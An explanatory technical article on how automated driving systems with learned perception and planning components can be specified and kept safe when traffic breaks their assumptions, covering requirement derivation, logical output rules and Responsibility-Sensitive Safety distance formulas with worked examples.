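# Safe behaviour of learned driving components when traffic breaks the assumptions they were built on

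## What does it mean for traffic to break a driving system's assumptions?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task. Its developers can promise safe behaviour only under certain assumptions about the surrounding traffic, and ordinary traffic sometimes breaks them. Suppose a vehicle controlled by such a system, called the ego vehicle, approaches a junction on a green light, and a van on the crossing road runs a red light and drives across its path. The ego vehicle's sensors all work, its software has no bug in the ordinary sense, and it has right of way, but its safety depended on the assumption that cross traffic would stop at red.

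Such a condition on the environment is an assumption, and a guarantee is what must be true of the system as long as its assumptions hold. Both matter more when there is no human driver to compensate for a failed assumption. The driverless-taxi company Waymo has passed 200 million fully autonomous miles, according to the title of its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026.

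### From sensor readings to steering

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) divides the system inside the vehicle into perception, planning and control. Perception turns sensor readings into a picture of the surroundings, such as a van or a green light. Planning uses that picture to choose the vehicle's path and speed, usually with a forecast of where other road users will go. Control turns the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration. According to the paper, perception and planning can use trained models, while control can keep using conventional algorithms. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, typically an object detector, predictor or planner.

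Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the van's shape and position. Radar gives its speed, and keeps working in heavy rain or fog that obscures a camera's view. The cameras detect the colour of the traffic light. Waymo also gives its vehicles a high-definition map, a stored record of the junction that it treats as another input alongside the sensors.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes what happens to these inputs. One trained model combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to identify objects and their properties, so that the system can react quickly. Another, a vision-language model (which handles both images and text), interprets rare and complicated scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories (paths with timing). A separate layer then checks each proposed trajectory. Waymo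 describes this layer as AI-based too, although the limits it enforces come from physics and traffic law. Training therefore shapes most stages between the sensors and the steering.

Companies disagree about how far to take this. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture, in which one network turns sensor data into driving decisions. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that Waymo's approach differs less from Tesla's than its reputation suggests, and points to EMMA, a Waymo research model that maps raw camera data directly to trajectories. But Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, sees a risk in competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems. He told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that even the best models still hallucinate.

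The dispute matters for the van because engineers can write the assumption down ("vehicles facing a red light slow to a stop") and check it while driving if the system keeps an explicit list of objects. A single network that turns pixels into steering has no such list, so engineers have to state the assumption in terms of the raw images or the finished trajectory. Waymo makes a similar argument for its own design, which keeps objects and road layout in readable form partly so that other software can check them. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but I know of no reason to think it wrong.

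Training also adds assumptions that nobody wrote down. A predictor that learned from recordings in which almost every driver stops at red may give the van's actual path a very low probability, and the planner may then pick a speed that suits an empty junction. The vehicle will not correct this by learning on the road. According to UN working material on AI in vehicles, summarised by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems do not train in the field, and a retrained model is a new version that engineers must validate again before release.

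### Inside the domain, outside the assumptions

Developers already limit where and when a driving system may operate. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes its definition from the engineering standard SAE J3016. The operational design domain is the operating conditions that developers designed the system for. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One system drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings. The other drives only within a fixed geographical area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

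A domain that excluded red-light runners would be of little use, although BSI's note to the definition allows a domain to require the absence of certain traffic characteristics. If the domain were treated as the list of assumptions, it would exclude them, and the van would take the ego vehicle outside its domain. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human or by reaching a minimal risk condition (a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash). This sequence suits fog that thickens over ten minutes, but there is too little time for it when a van enters the junction a second or two before impact, and a driverless taxi has no human to hand over to.

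Regulators have mostly treated misbehaving road users as part of the domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers self-parking vehicles, sets separate duties for nominal scenarios, critical scenarios and the boundaries of the domain. In critical scenarios, the vehicle must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path. The European Commission can require this because it also caps the speed at 30 km/h, whereas nobody could guarantee it unconditionally on a city street at normal speed.

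### A guarantee with a condition attached

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) give the general form of such a promise. A verification theorem for an agent states that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For the junction, φ might include "cross traffic stops at red" and ψ might include "the ego vehicle does not collide with cross traffic".

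In logic, "if φ then ψ" is false only when φ is true and ψ is false. When φ is false, the statement is true whether or not ψ is. So the theorem remains true whether the ego vehicle brakes and misses the van or accelerates into it, and a crash would not mean that the proof contained a mistake.

In practice φ is a long conjunction of assumptions, φ₁ and φ₂ and so on, such as that cross traffic stops at red, that the car ahead brakes no harder than a stated limit, and that the map matches the road. If ψ is likewise a list of guarantees, and the engineers have proved only that the whole of φ implies the whole of ψ, then one false assumption removes the proof's support for every guarantee. When the van runs its red light, the proof no longer supports even the claim that the ego vehicle stays off the pavement, although the van has no bearing on that.

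Russell and colleagues treat this as a problem of validity ("Did I build the right system?") rather than verification ("Did I build the system right?"). They describe two ways for a verified agent to go wrong: the assumptions φ may be false in the real world, so that its behaviour violates the requirements ψ, or the agent may satisfy ψ and still do something highly undesirable. The undesirable result may come from satisfying ψ while φ is false. For example, a requirement to move off promptly on green is harmless if cross traffic stops but dangerous if a van is coming through. In other cases ψ is wrong from the start, as with their robot vacuum cleaner, which is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and so keeps dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again.

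More proof effort will not help with the van, because the proof was never at fault. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) makes the same point about verified software in general, whose assumptions about its environment can easily fail to hold. Engineers also cannot prove that they chose φ well, because "desirable" has no separate formal definition to prove anything against, so they have to look at traffic.

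One response is to weaken φ until it covers vans that run red lights. This works up to a point, but each weakening makes ψ harder to meet. A vehicle that must be able to stop for any van at any green light will crawl through every junction. With no assumptions, it could guarantee very little, since another driver can hit even a parked car. Another response, which Russell and colleagues mention for robots in partly unknown environments, is to verify only that the system acts correctly given the information it has. This avoids modelling the real environment but leaves the occupants exposed to hazards missing from that information, such as a van behind a parked lorry. Some assumption that traffic can break will remain, so the designer still has to decide what the vehicle should do when that happens.

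### How input can be inconsistent

An environment is consistent when all the stated assumptions hold at the same time. Input is inconsistent when it contradicts an assumption or itself, which can happen in three ways.

**A road user breaks a rule.** The van, the running example, does this, as does a driver who suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. The system may perceive the scene perfectly in such cases, but the difficulty is in forecasting what the road user will do and planning from that forecast.

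**Two sources of instruction contradict each other.** The light is green, but a police officer in the junction signals the ego vehicle to stop. Nobody has broken a rule and the cameras have read both signals correctly, but the vehicle cannot obey both. This breaks the assumption that the traffic light settles who may go. Traffic law generally ranks the officer above the light, so the system can resolve the conflict if it recognises the officer as an officer and the gesture as an order. Waymo uses its vision-language model for hand signals at collision sites, but concedes that such models are too slow for real-time control and weak at spatial awareness. They supply hints to a faster system that does the driving.

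**Sensor readings contradict each other, the map or physics.** Radar may report an object closing fast where lidar shows empty road, or the map may have a through lane where the cameras show a temporary stop sign. A tracked car may appear 30 metres further on after a tenth of a second, which would require a speed of 300 metres per second. At least one reading or inference must be wrong, but the contradiction alone does not show which. A vehicle with several kinds of sensor will meet more of these contradictions than one with only cameras. This is an advantage, because the camera-only vehicle may make the same errors with no other kind of sensor to reveal them.

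A vehicle may be unable to tell which kind of failure it is facing. When a van approaches on a crossing road, the ego vehicle usually cannot see the van's traffic light and infers from its own green that the van has a red. If the van keeps coming, its driver may have run the light, the signals may have failed and be showing green both ways, or the camera may have misread the ego vehicle's own light. All three are reasons to brake, so the vehicle can brake before identifying the cause. It still needs to identify the cause before driving on, because once the van has passed, the vehicle can go if the van ran a red but should keep waiting if its own light is red.

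### Faults and unfamiliar scenes

A hardware fault, such as a dead lidar unit or a leaking brake line, differs from traffic that breaks the system's assumptions because the failure is in the vehicle, and the traffic around it may be entirely consistent. Regulators distinguish the two, and the UN's draft guidance (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*) lists nominal, critical and failure situations separately. A failing sensor produces contradictory readings, but so can healthy sensors in fog or beside a glass building, and the right responses differ. The European Commission makes this distinction for self-parking vehicles. A vehicle that recognises damage to itself must go directly to its minimal risk condition, while one that only appears to have left its domain because of a brief positioning error may continue as soon as it has confirmed its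 position.

Input can also be merely unfamiliar. Kuwajima and colleagues describe how a model's performance deteriorates as the data it receives in operation drifts away from the data its developers tested it on. This drift goes by names such as covariate shift, distributional shift and concept drift. A new design of delivery scooter is unfamiliar in this sense, yet it may obey every traffic rule and contradict no sensor. The van, by contrast, breaks an assumption but looks like thousands of other vans, in good light, on an ordinary road, so a detector of unusual images could well classify it as normal.

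Some guarantees for learned components are statistical and assume that operational data resembles the test data. Drift breaks that assumption, but it concerns the data in bulk, and engineers can test it over weeks of driving, whereas "cross traffic stops at red" can fail at one junction on an otherwise typical day.

### What graceful degradation asks for

The theorem doesn't constrain behaviour once φ is false, so the designer has to add a requirement for that case. This requirement is usually called graceful degradation, which means that performance falls only in proportion to the violation and recovers when the violation ends. If the van creeps half a metre over its stop line, the ego vehicle slows slightly. If the van comes through at speed, the ego vehicle brakes hard, and its passengers lose some comfort and a few seconds. If there is no room to avoid a collision, the ego vehicle should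 at least reduce its speed before impact. It still meets the requirements that the van's violation doesn't affect, such as staying off the pavement, and it drives on once the junction is clear. Making "in proportion" precise requires formal definitions and numbers.

The requirement rules out arbitrary behaviour, which the theorem alone allows. Such behaviour is a practical worry with learned components because their training data may contain few situations that break an assumption, and good average performance is weak evidence of how a planner will behave in those situations.

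It also excludes stopping at every anomaly. Stopping is sometimes right, but sensors, map and traffic often contradict each other in small ways, and a vehicle that halts each time becomes an obstacle. Drivers behind it brake sharply or pull out around it, which breaks the assumptions of the next automated vehicle.

The European Commission's tests for self-parking vehicles already include a modest version of this idea. In one test, an examiner places an object beside the vehicle's path, and the vehicle must react proportionately and adapt its speed. In another, the object lies on the path, and the vehicle must stop before reaching it and continue once the examiner removes it. These tests take place in parking areas, at speeds where the vehicle can nearly always stop. At a city junction, a vehicle with a van already in front of it may have to choose between more and less harmful outcomes.

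## How can a safety requirement be written for a component that learned from data?

The ego vehicle brakes for the van only if its detector finds the van, so engineers have to turn a requirement for the vehicle ("no collision with cross traffic") into a requirement for the detector. For conventional software, they would write a specification. For example, a braking controller takes a speed and a distance and returns a deceleration, and engineers can specify the formula, the speeds for which it holds and the largest permissible error. A neural network that finds vehicles in camera images has no such specification. Its developers collected images, drew boxes around the vehicles, and adjusted the network's parameters until its boxes mostly matched theirs.

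According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data specify correct functioning for a learned component. Nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar reading, so this specification is always incomplete. Developers fill the gaps by relying on a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should produce an output between their labels. A written definition would remove this reliance, but it is unclear how to define in terms of pixels what it means for an image to contain a car.

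The preconditions are missing too. If every training image of a van comes from a dry street in daytime, "dry" and "daytime" are preconditions of the detector, but no document lists them, and the network still returns an answer on a wet night. Training also tends to trade accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, because this lowers the overall error. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) notes that leaving requirements implicit in the data is part of the appeal of machine learning, but considers it a significant problem for rare events such as safety incidents, since developers must still show that the system controls the risk.

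### Test data as the requirement

Kuwajima and colleagues propose using the test data as the specification. In current practice, developers collect one pool of data and split it into a training set and a test set. The two sets resemble each other, but nobody has shown that either resembles the traffic the vehicle will meet. Under the proposal, the developer and the customer first agree on the operating conditions and how common each is, then collect test data to match. For each condition, they also agree on a confusion matrix, a table of how often the component may mistake one class of object for another.

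Their example is a classifier that separates pedestrians from vehicles. Fine days supply 40% of the test data, fine nights 30%, rainy days 20% and rainy nights 10%. The required results in fine weather are:

| Condition | Pedestrians classified correctly | Pedestrians mistaken for vehicles | Vehicles classified correctly | Vehicles mistaken for pedestrians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine, day | 90% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
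| Fine, night | 85% | 15% | 85% | 15% |

The daytime row favours pedestrians because more of them are out then. The numbers only illustrate the format, and a real requirement would have to be far stricter. The format is useful because a tester can check each row separately, and an operator can compare the agreed shares with the fleet's actual driving and notice, for instance, that half of that driving now happens at night.

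The proposal needs an addition for rare cases such as red-light runners. Suppose a vehicle runs the red light at one junction crossing in 10,000. A test set of 10,000 crossings that mirrors traffic will contain about one such case, and a component can fail it and still pass the test. The case needs its own row, with its own required performance and many more examples than its share of traffic. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) partly meets this need. It presents AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring learned components, in which engineers keep a verification set apart from the development team and fill it with difficult but realistic cases. This conflicts with a test set that mirrors traffic only if testers want a single overall score, because they can instead measure performance separately in each condition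 and then weight the results by how often each condition occurs.

### Working back from the brakes

An error table doesn't explain where its 90% comes from. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, derive the requirement on perception from the safety of the whole vehicle, using an idea from program verification called the weakest precondition. Let S be the set of safe states, such as those in which the ego vehicle can still stop before an obstacle. The controller, which here includes the planner, receives a picture of the surroundings and acts on it. Its weakest precondition, wp(controller)(S), is the set of all pictures on which it acts safely, so that the vehicle stays in S. The requirement on perception is then

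x ∈ S ⇒ perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S)

In words, whenever the actual situation x is safe, perception must give the controller an estimate of the situation that leads it to act safely. The estimate need not be accurate. For example, perception is allowed to place a van two metres too close if the controller still brakes in time.

The requirement also survives a change of controller, provided that the new controller acts safely on every picture that the old one could handle, or wp(controller)(S) ⊆ wp(controller′)(S). (Rueß and Burton print this inclusion the other way round, which looks like a slip, since it would admit a controller that needs better perception than the old one did.)

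Their running example is emergency braking, but they give no figures for it. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives figures for a car approaching a stationary vehicle. The car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), plans to brake gently at 1 m/s², can brake at up to 8 m/s², and aims to stop 5 metres short of the vehicle.

Braking from 15 m/s at 1 m/s² takes 15² / (2 × 1) = 112.5 metres. With the 5-metre gap, the detector must report the stationary vehicle from 117.5 metres away.

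If there is a latency of half a second between the sensor reading and the braking, the car travels another 7.5 metres before it brakes, so the required detection range rises to 125 metres.

**Tolerated misses.** While the detector misses the stationary vehicle, the planner treats the road as clear, and in the model the car speeds up again at 1 m/s². When detection returns, the car can brake at 8 m/s². Say that the miss begins when the car has slowed to speed v, with v²/2 + 5 metres left to the obstacle, and lasts τ seconds. The car avoids contact if

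(v + τ)² / 16 ≤ v²/2 + 5 − vτ − τ²/2

The left side is the distance the car needs to stop from its new speed, and the right side is the distance remaining. The least favourable speed is v = 9τ/7. Substituting it gives τ² ≤ 35/9, so the miss may last at most 1.97 seconds, which matches Czarnecki and Kuwajima's figure. The worst moment for a miss is late in the approach, when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is 8 metres from the obstacle. A miss at the very start could last almost seven seconds, because the car is already at its maximum speed and has plenty of room.

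At ten frames a second, the planned stop takes 150 frames, and fewer than 19 missed frames cannot cause a collision, however they are spread. Czarnecki and Kuwajima account for reaction delay by adding it to the time without braking. With half a second of latency, a single run of misses can last only 1.47 seconds, or fewer than 14 frames by the same rounding, which is about 9% of the approach. If the misses come in several separate runs, each may add its own delay, which lowers the limit further.

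The complete requirement for this scenario is that the detector must report a stationary vehicle from 125 metres, with no more than half a second of latency, and miss fewer than 14 frames in a row. This depends on assumptions, including that the obstacle stays still and that the road surface allows braking at 8 m/s². It also doesn't carry over to the van that comes into view two seconds before impact. The detector gets only about 20 frames in that time, so it could miss the van for most of the encounter and still be within the limit on missed frames. Engineers have to repeat the derivation for each kind of scenario, and for moving traffic they need formulas for safe distance, which the next section covers.

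### From missed frames to a permitted rate

In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's method, MoSAFE, engineers work backwards from the vehicle's behaviour to the planner, then to the tracker (which follows objects from frame to frame), then to the detector. At each step they look for hazardous error patterns, which are sequences of errors long or dense enough to cause dangerous behaviour in the next module. A single missed frame is rarely hazardous, because the tracker keeps an object on record for a few frames after the detector loses it.

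Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on WISE-ADS, a working driving system with a lidar-based neural detector, running in a detailed simulator. In this set-up the car stops within 56 frames. The model predicted that the system could tolerate 16 missed frames, 7 that would be harmless and another 9 that the tracker would bridge. They then deleted the obstacle from runs of consecutive frames, at the moment the model identified as worst, and repeated each test 100 times. With 23 missing frames there were no collisions, with 24 the car crashed in 17% of runs, and with 27 it crashed every time. The predicted limit was lower than the measured one mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could during a miss.

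The requirement is based on the simulator's figure and limits the probability of 24 or more misses in 56 frames. The model's limit of 16 seems the better choice, because no crashes in 100 runs is still compatible with a true crash rate of about 3%, and the runs all used a single, carefully arranged approach.

The last step turns the count into a rate. The crash rate for a scenario is the rate at which the scenario occurs, times the probability of a hazardous pattern in it, times the probability that the pattern leads to a crash. MoSAFE sets the last probability to 1 as a cautious assumption. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle once per kilometre, and its developers allow one such crash per 100 million kilometres. The hazardous pattern may then occur in at most one in 100 million approaches.

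The backward derivation stops at the detector, since nobody can compute a weakest precondition over images. Testers have to estimate the probability of a hazardous pattern from recordings, which they divide by factors such as vehicle type, weather and road layout. They would need about 300 million approaches with no hazardous pattern to demonstrate a probability of one in 100 million directly at the usual 95% confidence. In practice they will have to combine recordings with other evidence, such as a second sensor that fails independently.

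An average miss rate is not enough, because it doesn't show how the misses are spread across vehicles. A detector with a 5% miss rate may miss an occasional frame of every vehicle, which is harmless, or it may miss one vehicle in twenty entirely. Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so whatever hides a vehicle in one frame tends to hide it in the next. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 5% of frames would have less than a one in 10¹⁶ chance of missing 24 frames out of 56.

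### Two chains of requirements from York

The same problem affects the stop-sign example in Paterson and colleagues. They start from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, set for instance by comparison with a careful human driver, and arrive at three requirements. When a stop sign on the vehicle's path is within 80 metres, the detector must find it in 95% of frames. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. If testers average the 95% over all signs, a detector can pass even if it misses one sign in twenty in every frame, so the 95% requirement has to hold for each sign.

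Paterson and colleagues then combine the three requirements into one target for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness and damage to the sign. Mean average precision is a standard score that covers missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. Because a network can offset missed signs with fewer false detections in a single score, they ask developers to show that the chosen threshold still satisfies all three original requirements.

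A more detailed chain comes from Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*. Their component detects lane markings for a car that keeps itself centred in its lane on a US highway at 31 m/s. Each level of requirement follows from the one above it:

| Level | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
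| Perception | Misjudge the car's sideways position by over 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row, and break this limit with a probability of no more than 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Network | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 |

Recall is the share of real lane markings that the network finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real. The precision target is stricter, so the chain tolerates missed markings far more readily than false ones. This makes sense because the tracker can extrapolate from earlier markings for up to 0.94 seconds, whereas a false marking immediately shifts the estimated centre of the lane.

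These figures are targets, and the study doesn't report a network that meets them. Some steps in the derivation are also weak. Shahbeigi and colleagues first calculate that accuracy must be at least 0.973, assuming that errors tend to persist from frame to frame. They then relax this to 0.889, citing safeguards elsewhere in the system and validation results. That raises the permitted error from 2.7% to 11.1%, but the recall and precision targets still use 2.7%. Another requirement caps the mean squared error of the detected lane position at "0.66 m", although squared error is measured in square metres. If the limit is meant to be 0.66 m², it corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the perception requirement allows. Writing down every step is still useful, because outsiders couldn't find such problems otherwise.

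### When a recorded assumption fails

All these requirements hold only under certain assumptions, which developers using AMLAS must record. Hawkins and colleagues require measures to check the key assumptions throughout operation and mechanisms to reduce the risk if any of them fails. In their example, developers have assured a pedestrian detector for daylight only, so the car measures the light level. When it gets too dark, the car hands control back to a human driver, though a driverless taxi would need a different mechanism.

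The 2025 version adds a log of deployment assumptions and a claim, which developers must support with evidence, that they will manage any violation of those assumptions acceptably. If monitoring shows that the component no longer meets its requirements, the wider system must be able to recover, such as by switching to another component or mode of operation, depending on the risk. But the open questions Paterson and colleagues list include how to design such monitoring and how to define precise metrics for the requirements.

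Neither version specifies what the component itself must output once an assumption has failed. A developer could satisfy AMLAS with a detector that behaves arbitrarily in the dark, as long as something else detects the darkness and takes over in time.

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, comes closer in its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*. One objective reads: "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." This applies to the architecture around the learned component, so a plausibility check outside the network could satisfy it. The objective doesn't specify how much performance can drop before an input no longer counts as tolerated. It also covers only part of the problem, because it is limited to unfamiliar data and a van running a red light may look entirely familiar.

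### Logical rules for the output

Some requirements need no thresholds, because they follow from common knowledge. A traffic light is not red and green at once, and it doesn't move. Developers can write such rules in propositional logic and check every output against them without knowing the correct answer.

*Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of doing this for ROAD-R, a dataset of 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. A network draws boxes around road users and signals, then labels each box from a set of 41 labels for what the object is, what it is doing and where it is. The dataset includes 243 rules about which labels can go together. Researchers trained six network architectures on it in the standard way. At least 89% of the predictions broke at least one rule, whatever confidence threshold the researchers chose for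 assigning a label. In one case, a network labelled a traffic light red, then both red and green one frame later.

A prediction counts towards the 89% if it breaks any of the 243 rules, many of which matter little for driving, so the figure doesn't measure how many predictions were dangerous. It does show that ordinary training fails to teach rules that every driver takes for granted. Part of the cause was the human labels, some of which also broke the rules, for example by marking a vehicle as both incoming and outgoing.

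Training can include the rules. Rueß and Burton describe turning a rule into a loss function, a penalty that training tries to reduce and that is zero only when the output satisfies the rule. Suppose the network scores "red" at r and "green" at g, and assigns a label when its score exceeds 0.5. A suitable penalty is

L = max(0, min(r, g) − 0.5)

With r = 0.8 and g = 0.6, the network assigns both labels and the penalty is 0.1. With g = 0.3, the penalty is zero. Such a penalty makes violations rarer but doesn't exclude them on new images. Developers can instead build the rules into the network so that its outputs always satisfy them. Giunchiglia and colleagues cite work in which this also improved performance.

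Obeying the rules is still a much weaker requirement than being correct, since a network that labels a red light green breaks no rule. The rules are also assumptions about the world that traffic can break. A lorry may carry a traffic light to a building site, and a faulty signal may show red and green together. Preventing contradictory outputs removes a useful warning. A light labelled both red and green gives the vehicle a reason to slow down, but a network that must choose one may report green with high confidence. It would be safer to enforce the rules on the final label but pass the original scores to a monitor.

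### One network from camera to steering

The backward derivation works because each module passes on something engineers can read, such as a distance or a list of objects. An end-to-end network like Tesla's need not produce either. Czarnecki and Kuwajima concede that their derivation of component requirements doesn't apply to systems that consist mainly of neural networks. It doesn't apply even if designers divide the network into modules, because the modules exchange arrays of numbers that have no agreed human meaning. Engineers can train a decoder to extract a list of vehicles from those numbers, but it recovers only part of the information, so it may list the van while the steering depends on something else.

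The requirements on the vehicle still apply. The limit of 1.97 seconds without braking describes the car's motion, so it holds whatever software is driving. Developers can also keep Kuwajima and colleagues' table of conditions, but list late braking or collisions in it instead of misclassified pedestrians. They can add a separate check on the proposed trajectory, as Waymo does.

Developers who use an end-to-end driving network cannot test its parts separately. Testers can run a detector on recorded drives and count its misses, but a recording cannot show what would have happened if the car had braked later. Testing a whole driving network therefore takes either a simulator that responds to the car and produces realistic sensor data, or a lot of real driving. Retraining the network also puts the whole safety argument in question, whereas the rest of the argument still holds if a new detector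 meets the old requirement.

There is a reasonable case for accepting these losses. Component requirements are only proxies for avoiding a collision with the van, and they can be stricter than necessary, as the gap between 16 and 23 missed frames shows. A list of objects also discards information that a single network could use, such as a driver's glance or the way a van dips as it brakes. The case is weakest for rare events, because whole-vehicle evidence is hardest to collect for them.

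Developers can train a driving system as a whole and still build parts of it from classical algorithms, written so that training can adjust them, with readable quantities passing between the parts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's derivation still applies to such a system. For a purely end-to-end car, the requirement about the van can refer only to the car's motion, for example that the car begins to brake within half a second of the van coming into view.

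## What can be guaranteed about collisions, and under what assumptions about other drivers?

For a stationary obstacle, the required braking distance follows from the ego vehicle's speed and brakes. For a moving vehicle, it also depends on what the other driver does next, and no way of driving is safe against everything another driver might do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) illustrates this with a car on a busy highway that has other cars close by on every side. If one of them swerves into it, the car cannot avoid the collision, and it could rule out such situations only by staying off the road.

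Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a model from three researchers at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. It guarantees only that the automated vehicle will never cause a crash, though other vehicles may still crash into it. RSS turns the legal duty of care into formulas for five rules. The car must not hit another from behind, and it must not cut in recklessly. It may use its right of way only if others give way. It must be careful where it cannot see far, and it must avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

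According to the introductory paper *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), such a rule reduces future safety to a condition on speeds and distances that a car can check now.

### The minimum following distance

Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car in a single lane. In the worst case that RSS considers, the car ahead brakes hard while the ego vehicle is accelerating. The ego vehicle takes some time to respond, then brakes only as hard as it can guarantee. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

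d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The symbols have the following meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v | Speed of the ego vehicle | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| u | Speed of the car ahead | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the ego vehicle | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the ego vehicle during the response time | 2 m/s² |
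| b | Braking that the ego vehicle guarantees after the response time | 4 m/s² |
| B | Hardest braking that it assumes of the car ahead | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms are the distance the ego vehicle covers before it brakes, here 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres. By then it is travelling at 21 m/s, so the third term, its braking distance, is 21² / 8 = 55.125 metres. The car ahead takes 20² / 16 = 25 metres to stop, and the ego vehicle can use that stretch of road too. The required gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres, or about two seconds of driving.

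### The proper response and the proof

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than *d*. The ego vehicle must then make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If the gap is still too small once it has stopped, it must stay stopped. The car ahead, in turn, must brake no harder than *B*.

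The proof that the ego vehicle never hits the car ahead works by induction over stretches of time:

1. The ego vehicle moves off only when the gap is safe. While the gap stays safe there is no collision, because the gap has to become too small before the cars can touch.
2. If the gap shrinks to d, it is still just long enough for the ego vehicle to respond, brake at b and stop behind the other car, even if that car brakes at B. So there is no collision before the gap becomes safe again or the ego vehicle stops.
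3. If the gap becomes safe again, the argument starts afresh from step 1. If the ego vehicle has stopped, it waits for a safe gap, and the argument starts afresh from there.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to several lanes with a similar formula for sideways distance. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, so keeping either distance safe is enough. The ego vehicle calculates an acceleration limit for each neighbouring car and obeys the strictest. If every driver responds properly, there are no collisions, a result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia".

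The formula needs a correction when the ego vehicle has better brakes than the car ahead because, as Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) show in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, it compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 25 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the car ahead travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². With the other values unchanged, the formula gives a gap of 5 metres. Although the ego vehicle can stop sooner, at that gap it would hit the car ahead while both were still moving. The paper's corrected equations use the moment when the two speeds are equal, which increases the gap to 11.25 metres.

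### When the car ahead brakes too hard

Return to the first example, with a gap of 40.375 metres, and suppose that the car ahead stops at 16 m/s², twice the assumed limit. It now needs only 12.5 metres to stop. The ego vehicle has 40.375 + 12.5 = 52.875 metres of road before it reaches the stationary car, and uses 10.25 of them before it brakes. With 42.625 metres left, braking at the guaranteed 4 m/s² gives an impact speed of

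√(21² − 2 × 4 × 42.625) = √100 = 10 m/s

If the ego vehicle can brake at 8 m/s², it needs only 27.6 metres and stops 15 metres short.

The same calculation for other violations gives these results:

| Braking of the car ahead | Impact speed if the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² | Braking needed to avoid a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 m/s² (the assumed limit) | No impact | 4.0 m/s² |
| 10 m/s² | 6.3 m/s | 4.4 m/s² |
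| 12 m/s² | 8.2 m/s | 4.7 m/s² |
| 16 m/s² | 10.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s² |
| Stops on the spot | 14.1 m/s | 7.3 m/s² |

The theorem covers only the first row. In the other rows, the car avoids a collision because it can brake harder than the theorem requires. With 8 m/s² of braking available, it would stop in time even if the car ahead hit a wall.

This spare capability exists only because the designer set b below what the brakes can deliver. If b had been set to the full 8 m/s², the required gap would shrink to 12.8 metres and the theorem would still hold. But when the car ahead stopped at 16 m/s², the ego vehicle would hit it at 14.1 m/s with its brakes fully applied. Two cars with identical brakes and equally valid proofs can therefore behave very differently once the assumption fails. A wet road can also remove the margin. If the tyres can manage only 4 m/s², braking cannot prevent the impact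 at 10 m/s.

### Compensating for other drivers' mistakes

The basic proper response allows the ego vehicle to keep braking at 4 m/s² until that impact. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore add a duty that formalises the fifth rule. When the situation is dangerous and the other driver has not responded properly, the ego vehicle must carry out an evasive manoeuvre, by braking, steering or both, if a legal one exists.

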